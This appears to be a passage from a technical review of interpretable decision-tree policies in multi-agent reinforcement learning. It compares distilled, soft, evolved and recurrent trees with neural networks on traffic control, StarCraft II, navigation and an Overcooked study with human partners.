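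The results at different validation budgets partly test whether the advantage came from finding a few exceptionally good trees. If it did, it should shrink when there are fewer episodes in which to find them. In Ingolstadt, the average queue was 19.77 with 1,000 validation episodes, 20.25 with 500 and 20.28 with 100. In Cologne, the corresponding figures were 16.72, 20.06 and 17.12. With 100 episodes, each set of trees can play only once on average, so careful selection is unlikely to account for most of the Ingolstadt result.

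The test has two weaknesses. Even one episode may be enough to rule out the worst trees, which would still give the trees an advantage over an expert chosen without testing. It is also unclear how many validation episodes each set played, because the published selection rule doesn't fit the traffic budgets. Reporting the average score of all 100 sets, along with the score of the best saved version of the network, would settle most of this.

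#### Smoothing out the network's mistakes

A tree of depth four must take the same action across large groups of situations. If the network usually makes the right choice in a group but sometimes makes an odd one, the tree learns only the usual choice. This would improve on the network whenever the odd choices are mistakes.

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) shows a similar effect with a single agent. It trained a tree to copy a network that keeps a simulated power grid running by switching connections. The tree earned 23% more reward than the network and kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the network. It chose the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test states and one of the top three in 99.9%, so when it differed from the network, it usually took the second- or third-ranked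 action.

Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons. Training had not fully converged, and the network still chose actions partly at random, while the tree always takes the same action in the same situation. They also fitted the tree only to states in which the grid was under stress, so the tree didn't use up tests on states where little could go wrong.

A random forest with 190,628 nodes, fitted to the same data, earned almost the same reward as the 199-node tree, so the results don't show that the tree did better because it was small. Like the tree, the forest takes a fixed action in each state, so consistency and the choice of training data seem more likely causes than size. Running the network with its most probable action every time would have been a useful check.

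Small neural networks can match their teachers too. In *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), a student network with 7% of its teacher's parameters did at least as well as the teacher. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the copying process, whether the student is a tree or a network.

Randomness is a less likely explanation in Ingolstadt, because a network trained by deep Q-learning normally takes the action with the highest estimated value after training. Smoothing remains possible, and the depth test is partly consistent with it, since trees of depth five did slightly worse than trees of depth four. But trees of depth four also did better than shallower ones, so simpler trees weren't better in general. Too little data would explain the result at depth five equally well.

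Copying the same expert into a small network would help isolate the effect of smoothing, but Chen and colleagues did not do this in the traffic tasks. IVIPER's results show that the team weights were not essential for beating the expert. With 500 validation episodes, its trees had an average queue of 20.08 ± 0.97 in Ingolstadt, clearly shorter than the expert's.

#### Different inputs and simple tasks

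The trees may also have had better inputs. The benchmark's version of MPLight receives the pressure on each intersection, which is the difference between the queues on incoming and outgoing roads. The printed tree tests the number of waiting vehicles directly. If the expert in these experiments received only pressure, the trees had different information, which might have helped them keep queues short.

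Other research suggests that traffic lights don't need complicated policies. *SymLight* (2025) searches for short formulas that score each possible light setting from the current traffic, and reports better results than various other methods on real-world traffic data. *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distils networks into similar formulas, selecting them both by how closely they match the network and by how well they control traffic. The formulas were competitive with most of the network types they copied, and transferred better to new traffic conditions.

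If a short formula is enough at each intersection, a well-trained tree can probably be legible in these tasks without losing much performance. In cooperative navigation, however, each agent must keep track of where its teammates are heading, and the trees' penalty was always at least 17% worse than the network's.

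## Training trees directly, and softening them

A tree trained to copy an expert learns what that expert would do on a team of experts, which may be wrong when its teammates are also trees. Training the trees directly on the team's reward avoids this, because each tree learns from the results of its own actions alongside its actual teammates. But the usual training methods adjust each parameter according to how a small change in it would affect the outcome, and in an ordinary decision tree such a change usually has no effect.

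Suppose a tree has one test, which sends the agent right if a feature is above 0.3 and left otherwise. If none of the 1,000 states in a batch has a value between 0.30 and 0.31, moving the threshold to 0.31 leaves every action the same. The gradient, which measures the effect of such small changes, is therefore zero. The average return over all possible states depends on the threshold, but the batch doesn't show which way to move it. Choosing the feature is even harder, because an ordinary tree can't be partway between testing one feature and testing another.

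### The differentiable decision tree

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, replace each yes/no test with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(w \cdot x - b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $w$ holds one weight for each feature, $b$ is the threshold and $a$ sets the steepness of the curve. The test gives a weight of $\mu$ to the "true" branch and $1-\mu$ to the "false" branch. With one test and two leaves, the probability of an action is

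$$f = \mu(x)\, y_{\text{true}} + (1 - \mu(x))\, y_{\text{false}}$$

where $y_{\text{true}}$ and $y_{\text{false}}$ are the probabilities that the two leaves give to that action. In a deeper tree, a leaf's weight is the product of the weights along its path, so branches of 0.8 and 0.6 lead to a leaf with a weight of 0.48. Every leaf contributes something to every decision.

This output changes smoothly with the threshold:

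$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial b} = -a\,\mu(1-\mu)\,(y_{\text{true}} - y_{\text{false}})$$

Because of the factor $a\mu(1-\mu)$, making a tree easier to read also makes it harder to train. Suppose $w \cdot x$ exceeds the threshold by 1. With $a = 1$, the test gives the true branch a weight of only 0.73, and the factor is 0.197. With $a = 10$, the true branch gets nearly all the weight, but the factor falls to 0.00045, so the tree learns almost nothing from states far from its thresholds.

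Silva and colleagues also compared two ways to train soft trees. In Q-learning, the leaves hold estimates of expected return. In policy-gradient methods, they hold action probabilities, and training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. They compared the methods on a chain of four states with the reward in the middle two, where the best threshold is 2.5. Q-learning had five thresholds at which the updates cancelled out and learning could stall, and only one of them was correct. Policy gradients had one, at about 2.47. Silva and colleagues therefore recommend policy gradients, but a four-state chain with one feature is weak evidence for larger tasks.

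### What rounding does to a soft tree

A soft test on a weighted sum is hard to read, so Silva and colleagues convert the trained tree into an ordinary one. In each test, they keep only the feature with the largest weight, divide the threshold by that weight, and replace the curve with a yes/no comparison. They also reduce each leaf to its most probable action.

Rounding can ruin a good policy. Suppose two agents must cover landmarks A and B, and each has a tree with one soft test. Its inputs are the agent's own distance from A, $x_1$, and its teammate's distance from A, $x_2$:

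$$\mu = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5(x_2 - 0.9x_1)}}$$

An agent goes to A if $\mu$ is above one half and to B otherwise. If it is 0.8 away from A and its teammate is 0.3 away, $\mu$ is 0.11 and it goes to B. The teammate runs the same test with the distances swapped, gets 0.93 and goes to A. Rounding keeps only $x_2$, the teammate's distance from A, because its weight of 1 is the largest. The test then checks only whether that distance is above 0, which is almost always true, so both agents go to A and nobody covers B.

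Rounding a soft tree can change its action even if each test already uses a single feature. Suppose the top test gives 0.55 to its left branch, where a second test gives 0.6 to action A and 0.4 to action B. The right branch gets 0.45 and leads straight to B. The soft tree gives A a weight of 0.33 and B a weight of 0.67, so it picks B. The rounded tree follows the branch with the larger weight at each test, so it picks A.

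Silva and colleagues measured how much performance is lost to rounding on four tasks, two of which involve a team. In the wildfire task, two drones track two spreading fires, and the reward falls as the distance from each fire to its nearest drone grows. In the StarCraft II task, three units explore a map and defeat as many enemies as they can in three minutes. In each of these two tasks, all the drones or units use copies of the same policy. The table includes rule lists, which are trees in which one branch of every test leads directly to a leaf. Higher scores are better throughout.

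| Policy | Cart-pole | Lunar Lander | Wildfire | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | 87.7 ± 21.3 | −86.7 ± 9.0 | 6.6 ± 1.2 |
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 ± 10.5 | −32.0 ± 3.8 | 6.6 ± 1.1 |
| Soft tree, rounded | 499.5 ± 0.8 | −88 ± 20.4 | −36.4 ± 2.6 | 4.2 ± 1.6 |
| Soft rule list | 500 | 84.5 ± 13.6 | −32.3 ± 4.8 | 11.3 ± 1.4 |
| Soft rule list, rounded | 414.4 ± 63.9 | −78.4 ± 32.2 | −39.8 ± 1.8 | 0.7 ± 1.3 |
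| Ordinary tree fitted to recordings | 66.3 ± 18.5 | −280.9 ± 60.6 | −67.9 ± 7.9 | −3.0 ± 0.0 |

The soft trees did at least as well as the networks on every task, but the rounded trees often did worse. In StarCraft II, rounding lowered the tree's score by 36%. The soft rule list had the best score of any policy on that task, but rounding lowered it by 94%. A soft tree's score is therefore a poor guide to the score of the rounded tree that people will read.

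Rounding did little harm in the wildfire task, probably because the task suits a simple rule. The fires always spread from southeast to northwest, and the rounded tree only moves north or west. The network is a weak baseline there, since even the tree fitted to recordings beat it. Silva and colleagues found that networks succeeded only with a narrow range of architectures.

The rounded trees also beat the trees fitted to recordings on all four tasks. This result is little evidence of how they would compare with VIPER and the methods derived from it, which correct the main fault of plain recordings by collecting data from the states the student reaches.

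### Training through hard tests

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, which avoids the final conversion by keeping the tree hard throughout training. It uses a straight-through gradient. The agent acts with hard tests, but the training step computes gradients as if the rounding had not happened.

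Suppose a test compares a feature value of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.7. The sigmoid of the difference, −0.2, is 0.45, which rounds to 0, so the agent takes the false branch. Rounding makes the exact gradient zero, so training uses the sigmoid's slope at that point instead, which is about 0.25. If the true branch favours actions that earn more reward, training lowers the threshold step by step, and once it drops below 0.5, the agent takes the true branch.

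SYMPOL picks features in the same way. Each test stores a weight and a threshold for every feature but uses only the feature with the highest weight. The gradient still reaches the other weights, so a test can switch to a different feature. The policy is therefore an ordinary tree throughout training and needs no rounding at the end. But the gradient is computed from a smooth function that the agent never uses, so a training step can go in the wrong direction.

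Hard trees are also less stable to train. Marton and colleagues explain that a new test at the top can change the whole policy at once by sending many observations down different paths. In reinforcement learning, this also changes the data the agent collects next. To stabilize training, they collect more steps between updates as the policy improves, and average gradients over larger batches. They also penalize large feature weights so that a test can switch features more easily. Only the policy is a tree; the critic remains a full network because people don't need to interpret it.

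According to Marton and colleagues, SYMPOL performs about as well as neural networks in most of their environments. The environments each have a single agent, so it is unclear how well the method would work when several trees learn at once and each changes the conditions the others learn in. Its split between a readable actor and an unreadable critic would at least fit centralised training.

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains hard trees without soft tests or an expert to copy. It improves the policy in small steps, using the heuristics normally used to fit regression trees, which predict numbers.

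### Evolving trees for a team of twelve

Evolutionary search needs no gradient because it only scores whole trees and keeps the better ones. In *Towards interpretable policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning tasks*, Crespi, Custode and Iacca evolve the tests in each tree and use Q-learning to learn the actions at the leaves.

A list of 500 integers encodes each tree, and a grammar turns the list into tests. The grammar has two options for a node (a test or a leaf), 34 features, and nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Each integer is divided by the number of options, and the remainder determines which option is used. Leaving out steps with only one option, the integers 4, 71 and 23 would give remainders of 0, 3 and 5, which select a test, the fourth feature and the sixth threshold. Together they check for an obstacle two squares below the agent.

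Each of the 12 agents has its own population of 60 trees. To score them, the method forms teams with one tree from each population, and each team plays 400 episodes. During these, every agent learns which action to take at each of its tree's leaves, treating its teammates as part of the environment. A tree's score is the 70th percentile of its agent's returns, because the average would include too many early episodes with random actions and the maximum would reward luck.

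The algorithm then makes new trees from the better ones by randomly changing their integers or swapping parts of two lists. After each generation, it also copies the best tree from one randomly chosen population to the others. A run lasts 40 generations, or up to 960,000 episodes, and takes about 30 hours on a 16-core machine.

The task is Battlefield, in which two teams of 12 fight on an 80 × 80 grid with walls. An agent earns 5 points for a kill and 0.9 for a hit, and receives small penalties for attacking, dying and letting time pass. It earns nothing for its teammates' kills, so, unlike the other multi-agent tasks, this one has no shared reward. The opposing team acts at random.

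In ten runs, the evolved teams killed all 12 opponents in 81% of test episodes on average. Seven of the ten teams did so in more than 90% of episodes, but one did so in only 1%.

Crespi, Ferigo and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Based Approach for Multi-Agent Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, tried evolving fewer tree structures than there are agents, so that some agents share a structure but still learn their own actions at the leaves. They also tried adding a hand-written tree to the starting populations. The averages below come from the results they list for each run.

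| Tree structures | Starting trees | Mean share of episodes won | Worst run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole team | Random | 51% | 0% | 99% |
| One per group of agents | Random | 75% | 38% | 100% |
| One per agent | Random | 81% | 1% | 98% |
| One per group of agents | Some hand-written | 68% | 0% | 99% |
| One per agent | Some hand-written | 84% | 54% | 100% |

Separate structures did better on average, but the hand-written tree made no statistically significant difference. The follow-up reports that the hand-written tree helped most when the whole team shared a structure, but its table lists the same ten results for that setting with and without that tree. At least one of those rows must be wrong, so this report's table leaves out the row for that setting.

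Neither paper trains a network on the task, so the gap in reward between these trees and a network is unknown. A team that reliably beats random opponents has learned to find and attack them, but a network might do it faster or with fewer losses. The trees' 34 features also help them considerably by summarising the raw grid as facts such as "enemy to the left" or the density of allies in an area.

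#### Reading an evolved tree

Each paper prints one or two example trees, with 13 tests and 14 leaves each. That is about the size of a full tree of depth four, but the tree in the first paper is long and narrow, so it reaches its usual move, up and to the left, only after 11 tests.

Crespi and colleagues can still describe what this agent does. It circles above the enemy and turns towards opponents that appear below it or to its right. If many allies are nearby, it moves back towards its own side. One leaf came up so rarely in training that its action is close to random.

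The printed tree also never checks for an enemy directly to the agent's left, although the opponents start on that side. A person could spot this gap in a few minutes and add a test, which would be much harder with a network.

### MIXRTs: soft trees with memory

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *MIXRTs*, keep the trees soft and add a memory, so that an agent can use what it observed earlier. The name stands for "mixing recurrent soft decision trees". Each test weighs the whole observation $o_t$ together with a hidden state $h_{t-1}$, a list of numbers carried over from the previous step:

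$$p = \sigma(w_o \cdot o_t + w_h \cdot h_{t-1} + c)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid with a steepness of 1, and $c$ is a constant. As before, each leaf's weight $P^l$ is the product of the weights along its path. Each leaf holds one number, $\theta^l$, and a tree's output is the weighted average of these numbers:

$$h_t = \sum_l P^l \theta^l$$

The agent's value for each action is this output multiplied by a learned number for that action. A single tree can therefore prefer at most two actions, the one with the highest number when the output is positive and the one with the lowest number when it is negative. Liu and colleagues add up 32 trees of depth three per agent, which makes the policy more expressive and training steadier. The 32 outputs also form the hidden state for the next step.

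#### From agents' values to a team value

During training, a second set of 16 trees gives each agent a positive weight $W_i$ according to the state of the game. The estimated value of a joint action is the weighted sum of the agents' own values:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i W_i Q_i$$

Suppose agent 1 values attacking at 4 and retreating at 1, agent 2 values them at 2 and 3, and their weights are 0.7 and 0.3. If each agent picks the action it values most, agent 1 attacks and agent 2 retreats, and the team value is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7, the highest of the four combinations. The agents can therefore act separately, without the mixing trees, and still pick the joint action with the highest estimated value.

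Liu and colleagues offer a proof that this always works, but it treats the weights as constants. In their formula, the mixing trees also take $Q_i$ as an input, so the weights can change with it. If raising agent 1's value from 1 to 2 cut its weight from 0.8 to 0.2 while agent 2's value stayed at 0, the team value would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. The guarantee holds only if the weights don't change in this way.

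#### Spread and StarCraft II

The comparison covers four methods that use recurrent networks. VDN adds up the agents' values, QMIX combines them with a network that never lowers the team value when an agent's value rises, and QTRAN and QPLEX allow more complicated combinations. MIXRTs trains by the same kind of Q-learning as these methods, so the stalling that Silva and colleagues found in their four-state chain did not prevent its soft trees from learning.

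In Spread, another name for cooperative navigation, MIXRTs and all the networks except QPLEX learned to cover about 95% of the landmarks with three agents. With four or five agents, MIXRTs reached 80% to 90% within 4 million steps, while the networks' results fluctuated much more.

In this task, distilled trees of depth four had a penalty at least 17% higher than the networks'. That penalty isn't comparable with the share of landmarks covered, because the share leaves out collisions and how far away an uncovered landmark is. But soft trees with memory evidently need not fall far behind networks here.

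In StarCraft II, Liu and colleagues trained each method eight times and tested it in 32 battles at a time. They give exact win rates for only some methods on three maps, and charts for the rest. The table combines these results with each method's number of learned parameters, in thousands.

| Units, own side against enemy | MIXRTs compared with the networks | MIXRTs | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN | QPLEX |
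|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines against 3 | Slightly ahead early in training | 20.9 | 28.3 | 46.1 | 58.5 | 275.7 |
| 8 Marines against 8 | Slightly ahead early in training | 37.0 | 32.5 | 83.7 | 79.9 | 587.1 |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots on each side | Near QMIX and QPLEX, slightly above VDN and QTRAN | 34.4 | 31.9 | 67.6 | 72.0 | 447.5 |
| 5 Marines against 6 | Wins 71.9%; VDN 74.0%, QTRAN 55.5% | 28.8 | 30.4 | 61.9 | 68.1 | 404.2 |
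| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | Wins 84.0%; VDN 82.0%, QTRAN 18.0% | 48.6 | 35.5 | 96.0 | 89.1 | 688.5 |
| 8 Marines against 9 | Wins 84.8%; VDN 75.8%, QTRAN 71.1% | 38.6 | 32.9 | 86.2 | 82.1 | 615.2 |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | Above the best network | 35.4 | 32.2 | 73.9 | 76.0 | 508.8 |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | Close to the best network | 62.7 | 39.3 | 124.2 | 107.9 | 955.7 |

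Liu and colleagues say their method did slightly better than the networks on the three maps with exact figures, but VDN had a higher average on the map with 5 Marines against 6.

One comparison isolates the effect of the agents' trees by replacing each agent's 32 trees with a recurrent network and keeping the mixing trees. On the same three maps, in the order of the table, the networks won 69.2%, 87.9% and 78.9% of battles, and the trees won 71.9%, 84.0% and 84.8%. The differences go both ways and are smaller than the variation between runs, so there is no clear performance gap. This is a much fairer test than most in the field because both kinds of agent have memory and are trained the same way.

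#### Depth and number of trees

Liu and colleagues also trained soft trees without memory, using Q-learning separately for each agent. These performed much worse than ensembles of soft trees with memory, which performed worse than the full method with its mixing trees. Because the first comparison added memory and ensembles together, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Greater depth improved all the tree methods, though those with memory and ensembles depended on it less. MIXRTs was unstable with few trees per agent but learned quickly with 32 to 64. Liu and colleagues chose a depth of three because they considered deeper trees harder to interpret.

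### How legible is a soft tree?

An agent in MIXRTs is harder to read than the depth-four trees of earlier sections, even though its trees are only three levels deep. A reader of an ordinary depth-four tree checks at most four comparisons, each on one named feature. A MIXRTs agent has 32 trees with seven tests each. All 224 tests affect every action, and each weighs every feature along with the hidden state.

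MIXRTs also has far more parameters than an ordinary tree. A tree of depth four has at most 15 features, 15 thresholds and 16 actions, or 46 entries in all. MIXRTs learns between 20,880 and 62,736 parameters, more than VDN's networks on six of the eight maps. Liu and colleagues consider it simpler than QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX because it has fewer parameters, but a policy with half as many parameters as a black box can still be too complex to interpret.

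Liu and colleagues answer that how the numbers are arranged matters more. Later layers in a deep network work on features computed by earlier layers, whereas every test in their trees acts directly on the inputs, so a reader can see which inputs carry the most weight in any test. They show one tree as a heat map. In one of its tests, the largest weights are on a particular enemy's position and visibility and on the agent's own health, and high values lead towards a leaf that favours attacking that enemy. Liu and colleagues concede that combining trees makes them somewhat less interpretable, but call the loss small because shallow trees are easy to describe.

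That answer holds for the observation but not for the hidden state. The numbers in the hidden state come from earlier tests on earlier hidden states, so they are invented features of the kind that make networks hard to read. A large weight on one of them shows that the past mattered, but not what the agent remembered. Marton and colleagues object even to soft trees without a memory, because tests on several features at once are hard to interpret. Silva and colleagues cite the same problem as a reason for rounding their soft trees.

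Liu and colleagues tested their ranking of feature importance by setting the lowest-ranked features to zero. In battles of 3 Marines against 3, the agents still won 97% of the time with the bottom 10% removed. With 5 Marines against 6, removing the bottom 10% cut the win rate from 63% to 42%, and removing 20% cut it to 16%. Looking only at the largest weights would therefore miss much of what decides a close battle. The test may exaggerate the effect, because a zero in these observations also means that a unit is dead or out of sight, so zeroing features can mislead the agents as well as deprive them of information.

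Neither user study tested whether people can follow a soft tree. Silva and colleagues asked 15 people to work out a cart-pole policy's action in five states, using a rounded tree, a rounded rule list and a simplified network. People were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated them as more usable. Liu and colleagues asked 20 people to judge the weights that the mixing trees gave to each agent, shown alongside images of the battle. People rated the weights' helpfulness at 4.05 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.26 for VDN and 3.00 for QMIX. Liu and colleagues left out the agents' own trees because their "overwhelmingly large features" might have frustrated people without expertise.

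The weights are useful in their own right because they show how much each agent counts towards the team's value. In one battle, a Zealot that had drifted away from the fighting had a weight of 0.16, while the two in combat had about 0.23 each. The weights don't show why an agent chose to attack or retreat.

### Instability and lost performance

Chen and colleagues write that directly trained trees learn unstably and perform worse. They cite work by Silva, Crespi, Liu and their co-authors, as well as *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, but give no supporting measurements. Marton and colleagues argue that the method in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* makes the learning problem harder than the original task and so suits only very simple tasks.

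The evolved trees support the criticism that training is unstable, since the same method won 98% of episodes in one run and 1% in another. Marton and colleagues also had to change how they collected data to keep hard trees stable. MIXRTs trained more steadily than several of the networks, but only with dozens of trees per agent.

Some hard trees performed worse than neural networks, but the soft trees did not. The soft trees of Silva and colleagues matched or beat their networks, and those of Liu and colleagues broadly did too. Converting Silva's soft trees into readable hard ones lowered their score from 97.9 to −88 in Lunar Lander and by about a third in StarCraft II. In the 2022 experiments of Milani and colleagues, trees trained directly by fitted Q-iteration almost never covered both targets, though coarse inputs may have held them back. The evolved trees were not compared with a network,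 so it is unknown whether they perform worse.

SYMPOL is the most promising exception, because its trees are hard from the start and it reports that they usually perform about as well as networks. Applying it to cooperative navigation with a depth limit of four would help to explain why the distilled trees still fall short of the networks there. If trees trained on the team's reward did clearly better at the same depth, copying the networks would be the cause of the shortfall. If they fell similarly short, the cause could be either the depth limit or unstable training.

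## Trees and networks as partners for people

A person can work out what a readable partner will do next and can change how it behaves, which a program on the same team usually can't do. Either ability might recover some of the reward lost by using a tree instead of a network. Paleja and colleagues tested both in Overcooked-AI by having people cook with the same tree under different conditions and comparing their scores with those of people who cooked with a network.

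They first looked at how poorly a trained network can fit a human partner. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they tested agents that earlier researchers had trained with imitations of human players. When the person passed ingredients across the middle counter, which saves both cooks a lot of walking, the agent stood still for about 80% of the remaining episode and the team scored 0. Because the agent could not use this strategy, the person had to adopt the agent's strategy of carrying ingredients around the ring, and the team then scored 40.

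### A tree with random leaves

The tree that Paleja and colleagues built makes hard tests on one feature at a time and learns with the straight-through gradient described in the previous section. It takes in 13 yes/no facts about what each cook is holding, the state of the pots and the objects on the counters, and outputs a macro-action such as "get an onion".

Each leaf in these trees assigns a probability to every macro-action, and the agent samples one according to those probabilities, whereas each leaf in the trees from earlier sections specifies a single action. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that fixed actions may be easier for people to understand, but trees with fixed actions did not reach scores similar to those of the probabilistic trees in training.

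A small invented tree suggests one reason:

```
if a pot is full: fetch a dish
otherwise: fetch an onion (70%) or put the onion in a pot (30%)
```

The second leaf covers two situations, because the tree never tests whether the cook is already holding an onion. If that leaf had to name a single action, "fetch an onion" would leave the cook standing with an onion in hand forever. The random choice gets the onion into the pot eventually. If each wrong draw costs one step, the cook wastes 2.3 steps on average every time. One more test removes the waste and the randomness together:

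```
if a pot is full: fetch a dish
otherwise:
    if holding an onion: put the onion in a pot
    otherwise: fetch an onion
```

Random leaves also make a tree less legible, because a reader can follow the tests to the right leaf and still not know what the agent will do. To limit this, Paleja and colleagues add a penalty meant to concentrate each leaf's probability on a few actions. The formula they print can't do this, because it penalises the sum of a leaf's probabilities, which is always 1. Their program presumably penalises something else, such as the raw scores used to compute the probabilities.

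### From 256 leaves to two or three

Larger trees were easier to train. Paleja and colleagues tried trees with 8 to 256 leaves in one of their kitchens and found that larger ones scored higher, so they trained with 256 leaves and pruned the tree afterwards.

Their method, contextual pruning, removes only the tests that make no difference. It starts at the top of the tree with the range of values each feature can take, here 0 to 1, and narrows that range along each branch. If a test's threshold lies outside the remaining range, every state that reaches the test gets the same result, so the method deletes the test and the branch that no state can reach. For example, a test of whether a yes/no feature exceeds 1.2 is always false. A test of whether the cook is holding an onion is also redundant if an earlier test on the same branch has already established that.

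The pruned tree is meant to behave exactly as the original did. Pruning left two leaves in the tree for one kitchen and three in the tree for the other. Paleja and colleagues describe this as a 64- to 128-fold reduction in depth, but a full tree with 256 leaves is only eight tests deep, so the figure must refer to the number of leaves.

The performance gap is more likely to come from the training than from a limit on the tree's size, the usual explanation when a readable tree scores badly. The tree had 256 leaves available during training but ended up using two or three, and people in the study could later extend it to 16. The need to keep it readable therefore did not stop it from using more tests. The form of the tests is not clearly to blame either, because with 13 yes/no features a large enough tree can reproduce any network that receives the same features and has no memory.

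### The gap in simulation

The study used two kitchens, each for 200 time steps. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the cooks, so they have to hand items across it. In Optional Collaboration, the cooks can work alone or together. This second kitchen has onions and tomatoes, and a soup that mixes them earns 50 points, compared with 30 for a soup with one ingredient. In both kitchens, cooks also earn smaller rewards for filling pots and picking up dishes and soups.

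Paleja and colleagues ran each trained policy 50 times with the simulated partner it had trained with:

| Kitchen | Tree | Network | Tree's relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 315.22 ± 14.59 | 403.16 ± 16.08 | 22% |
| Optional Collaboration | 171.46 ± 18.89 | 295.02 ± 1.86 | 42% |

In Forced Coordination, serving a soup earns 60 points, or about 77 including the smaller rewards if the soup takes three ingredients. The tree's team therefore made roughly four soups and the network's team roughly five.

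The larger loss in Optional Collaboration is consistent with the small size of the trees. Behind a barrier, a cook may mostly pick up and pass items, which two leaves can nearly cover. In the open kitchen, three leaves have to cover ingredients, pots, dishes and serving, and much of the work therefore depends on random choice.

Part of the gap may come from training, because the tree trained with one partner and the network with 96. The network used fictitious co-play, a method meant to prepare an agent for people of different abilities. To get the 96 partners, Paleja and colleagues trained 32 in each kitchen and kept an early, a middle and a late version of each. The 22% and 42% therefore reflect both the use of a tree and the partner it trained with.

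It is also unclear who the network's partner was in the simulated test. The network's scores in Optional Collaboration varied by only ±1.86, and they should have varied much more if it had been paired with the whole population, a third of which acted at random. Either the partner was one program, or the network's score hardly depended on what its partner did.

### Two pairs of hand-written rules

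For comparison, Paleja and colleagues wrote two simple programs that each control a pair of cooks in Optional Collaboration. In the first, the cooks ignore each other and each make single-ingredient soups. This pair scored 306. In the second, the cooks pass ingredients across the central counter so that they can make mixed soups. This pair scored 408, even though passing takes extra steps.

The network scored 295, close to the score of the pair that doesn't cooperate at all. This fits the suspicion that training with so many random partners taught it to work alone. The tree scored 171, which is 135 points below the pair that doesn't cooperate. That gap is larger than the network's lead over the tree. Competent cooking, without any better coordination, could have recovered most of the points the tree lost.

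The 408 points also put a limit on how much of the gap can be due to legibility. In the earlier formula for the measured gap, $D = C - e + t$, $C$ is the cost of legibility, and $e$ and $t$ are the training shortfalls of the network and the tree. If the sharing rules count as readable, the best readable team scores at least 408. Then

$$t \ge 408 - 171 = 237, \qquad e \ge 408 - 295 = 113$$

The tree's training shortfall alone is almost twice the measured gap of 124. If 408 were the best score any policy could reach, $C$, the score lost by requiring a readable policy, would be zero, and the 124 points would be the difference between the tree's shortfall and the network's. Nobody knows the true maximum, so $C$ could still be large, but only if some unreadable policy can do much better than the network in this study.

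This argument depends on the rules being readable in the same sense as the trees. A strategy of passing ingredients is easy to describe in a sentence, but Paleja and colleagues do not print the program. The program might need more than 16 leaves, or track something the 13 features leave out.

The 408 points came from two programs written for each other. One cook puts a tomato on the counter because the other will pick it up. With a partner that never looks at the counter, the same cook might do worse than one that works alone, much as the team in the ring-shaped kitchen scored 0 when the person and the agent had different habits. *The Hanabi Challenge*, a 2019 paper on a cooperative card game, paired learning agents from separate training runs, and they scored only slightly above zero. A high score with a matching partner is therefore weak evidence of how well the rules would work with a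 person, and Paleja and colleagues did not have people play with them.

### Fifty people and five kinds of partner

In the user study, 50 people aged 18 to 32 each played four rounds in both kitchens, with the kitchens in random order. Paleja and colleagues told them to aim for the highest score in the last round. Each person was assigned at random to one of five partners, ten people to each:

- **The editable tree.** After each round, people could add or remove tests, change the features that the tests used, and set the actions and probabilities at the leaves. They could go down to a depth of four and had no time limit.
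- **The retrained tree.** After each round, the program fitted a model of the person to their recent play and trained the tree with it for five minutes. It kept the old tree if the new one did worse in simulation. People then saw the result.
- **The visible tree.** It never changed, and people could look at it between rounds.
- **The hidden tree.** This was the same unchanging tree, but people never saw it.
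- **The network.** It also stayed the same, and people had nothing to look at.

The first four groups started with the same tree in each kitchen, so differences between them come from what happened between rounds or from chance. The network also differs from the trees in starting skill, which Paleja and colleagues call a confound. If people do better with the network, the reason could be that it was more skilled at the start.

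#### The network's lead

The main analysis compares each person's best score from the four rounds. The table gives the p-values for the network's lead over each tree. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two partners were equally good.

| Partner | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Editable tree | p < 0.001 | Not significant |
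| Retrained tree | p < 0.01 | p < 0.001 |
| Visible tree | p < 0.01 | p < 0.001 |
| Hidden tree | p < 0.05 | p < 0.001 |

The gap in simulation carried over to human partners, except when people could edit the tree in Optional Collaboration. Paleja and colleagues chart people's scores but don't list the averages, so the gap with people can't be compared exactly with the 22% and 42%.

No group came near the 408 points scored with the sharing rules, not even those with the editable tree. The tree's features include the objects on the counter, so people might have been able to program it to help pass ingredients. But they could edit it only three times in each kitchen, and they also had to think of the strategy and play their own half of it.

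#### Editing the tree

In Optional Collaboration, people with the editable tree reached higher best scores than people with the retrained, visible or hidden tree (p < 0.05 in each case). All four groups began with the same three-leaf tree, so people recovered this reward by changing the policy. The edited trees had at most 16 leaves, so their higher scores are direct evidence that there were better readable trees that training had failed to find.

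Using each person's best score from four rounds favors editing, though, because more varied scores tend to have a higher maximum. If a person's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 20 points, their best of four will be about 21 points above their average. With a standard deviation of 60, it will be about 62 points above. People who changed their partner between rounds probably had more varied scores than people whose partner stayed the same.

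The last round avoids this problem, and it was also the one people had been told to maximise. In that round of Optional Collaboration, the editable tree significantly outperformed only the visible tree. The network still beat the retrained, visible and hidden trees (p < 0.01), and its lead over the editable tree was still not significant. Editing probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the main analysis.

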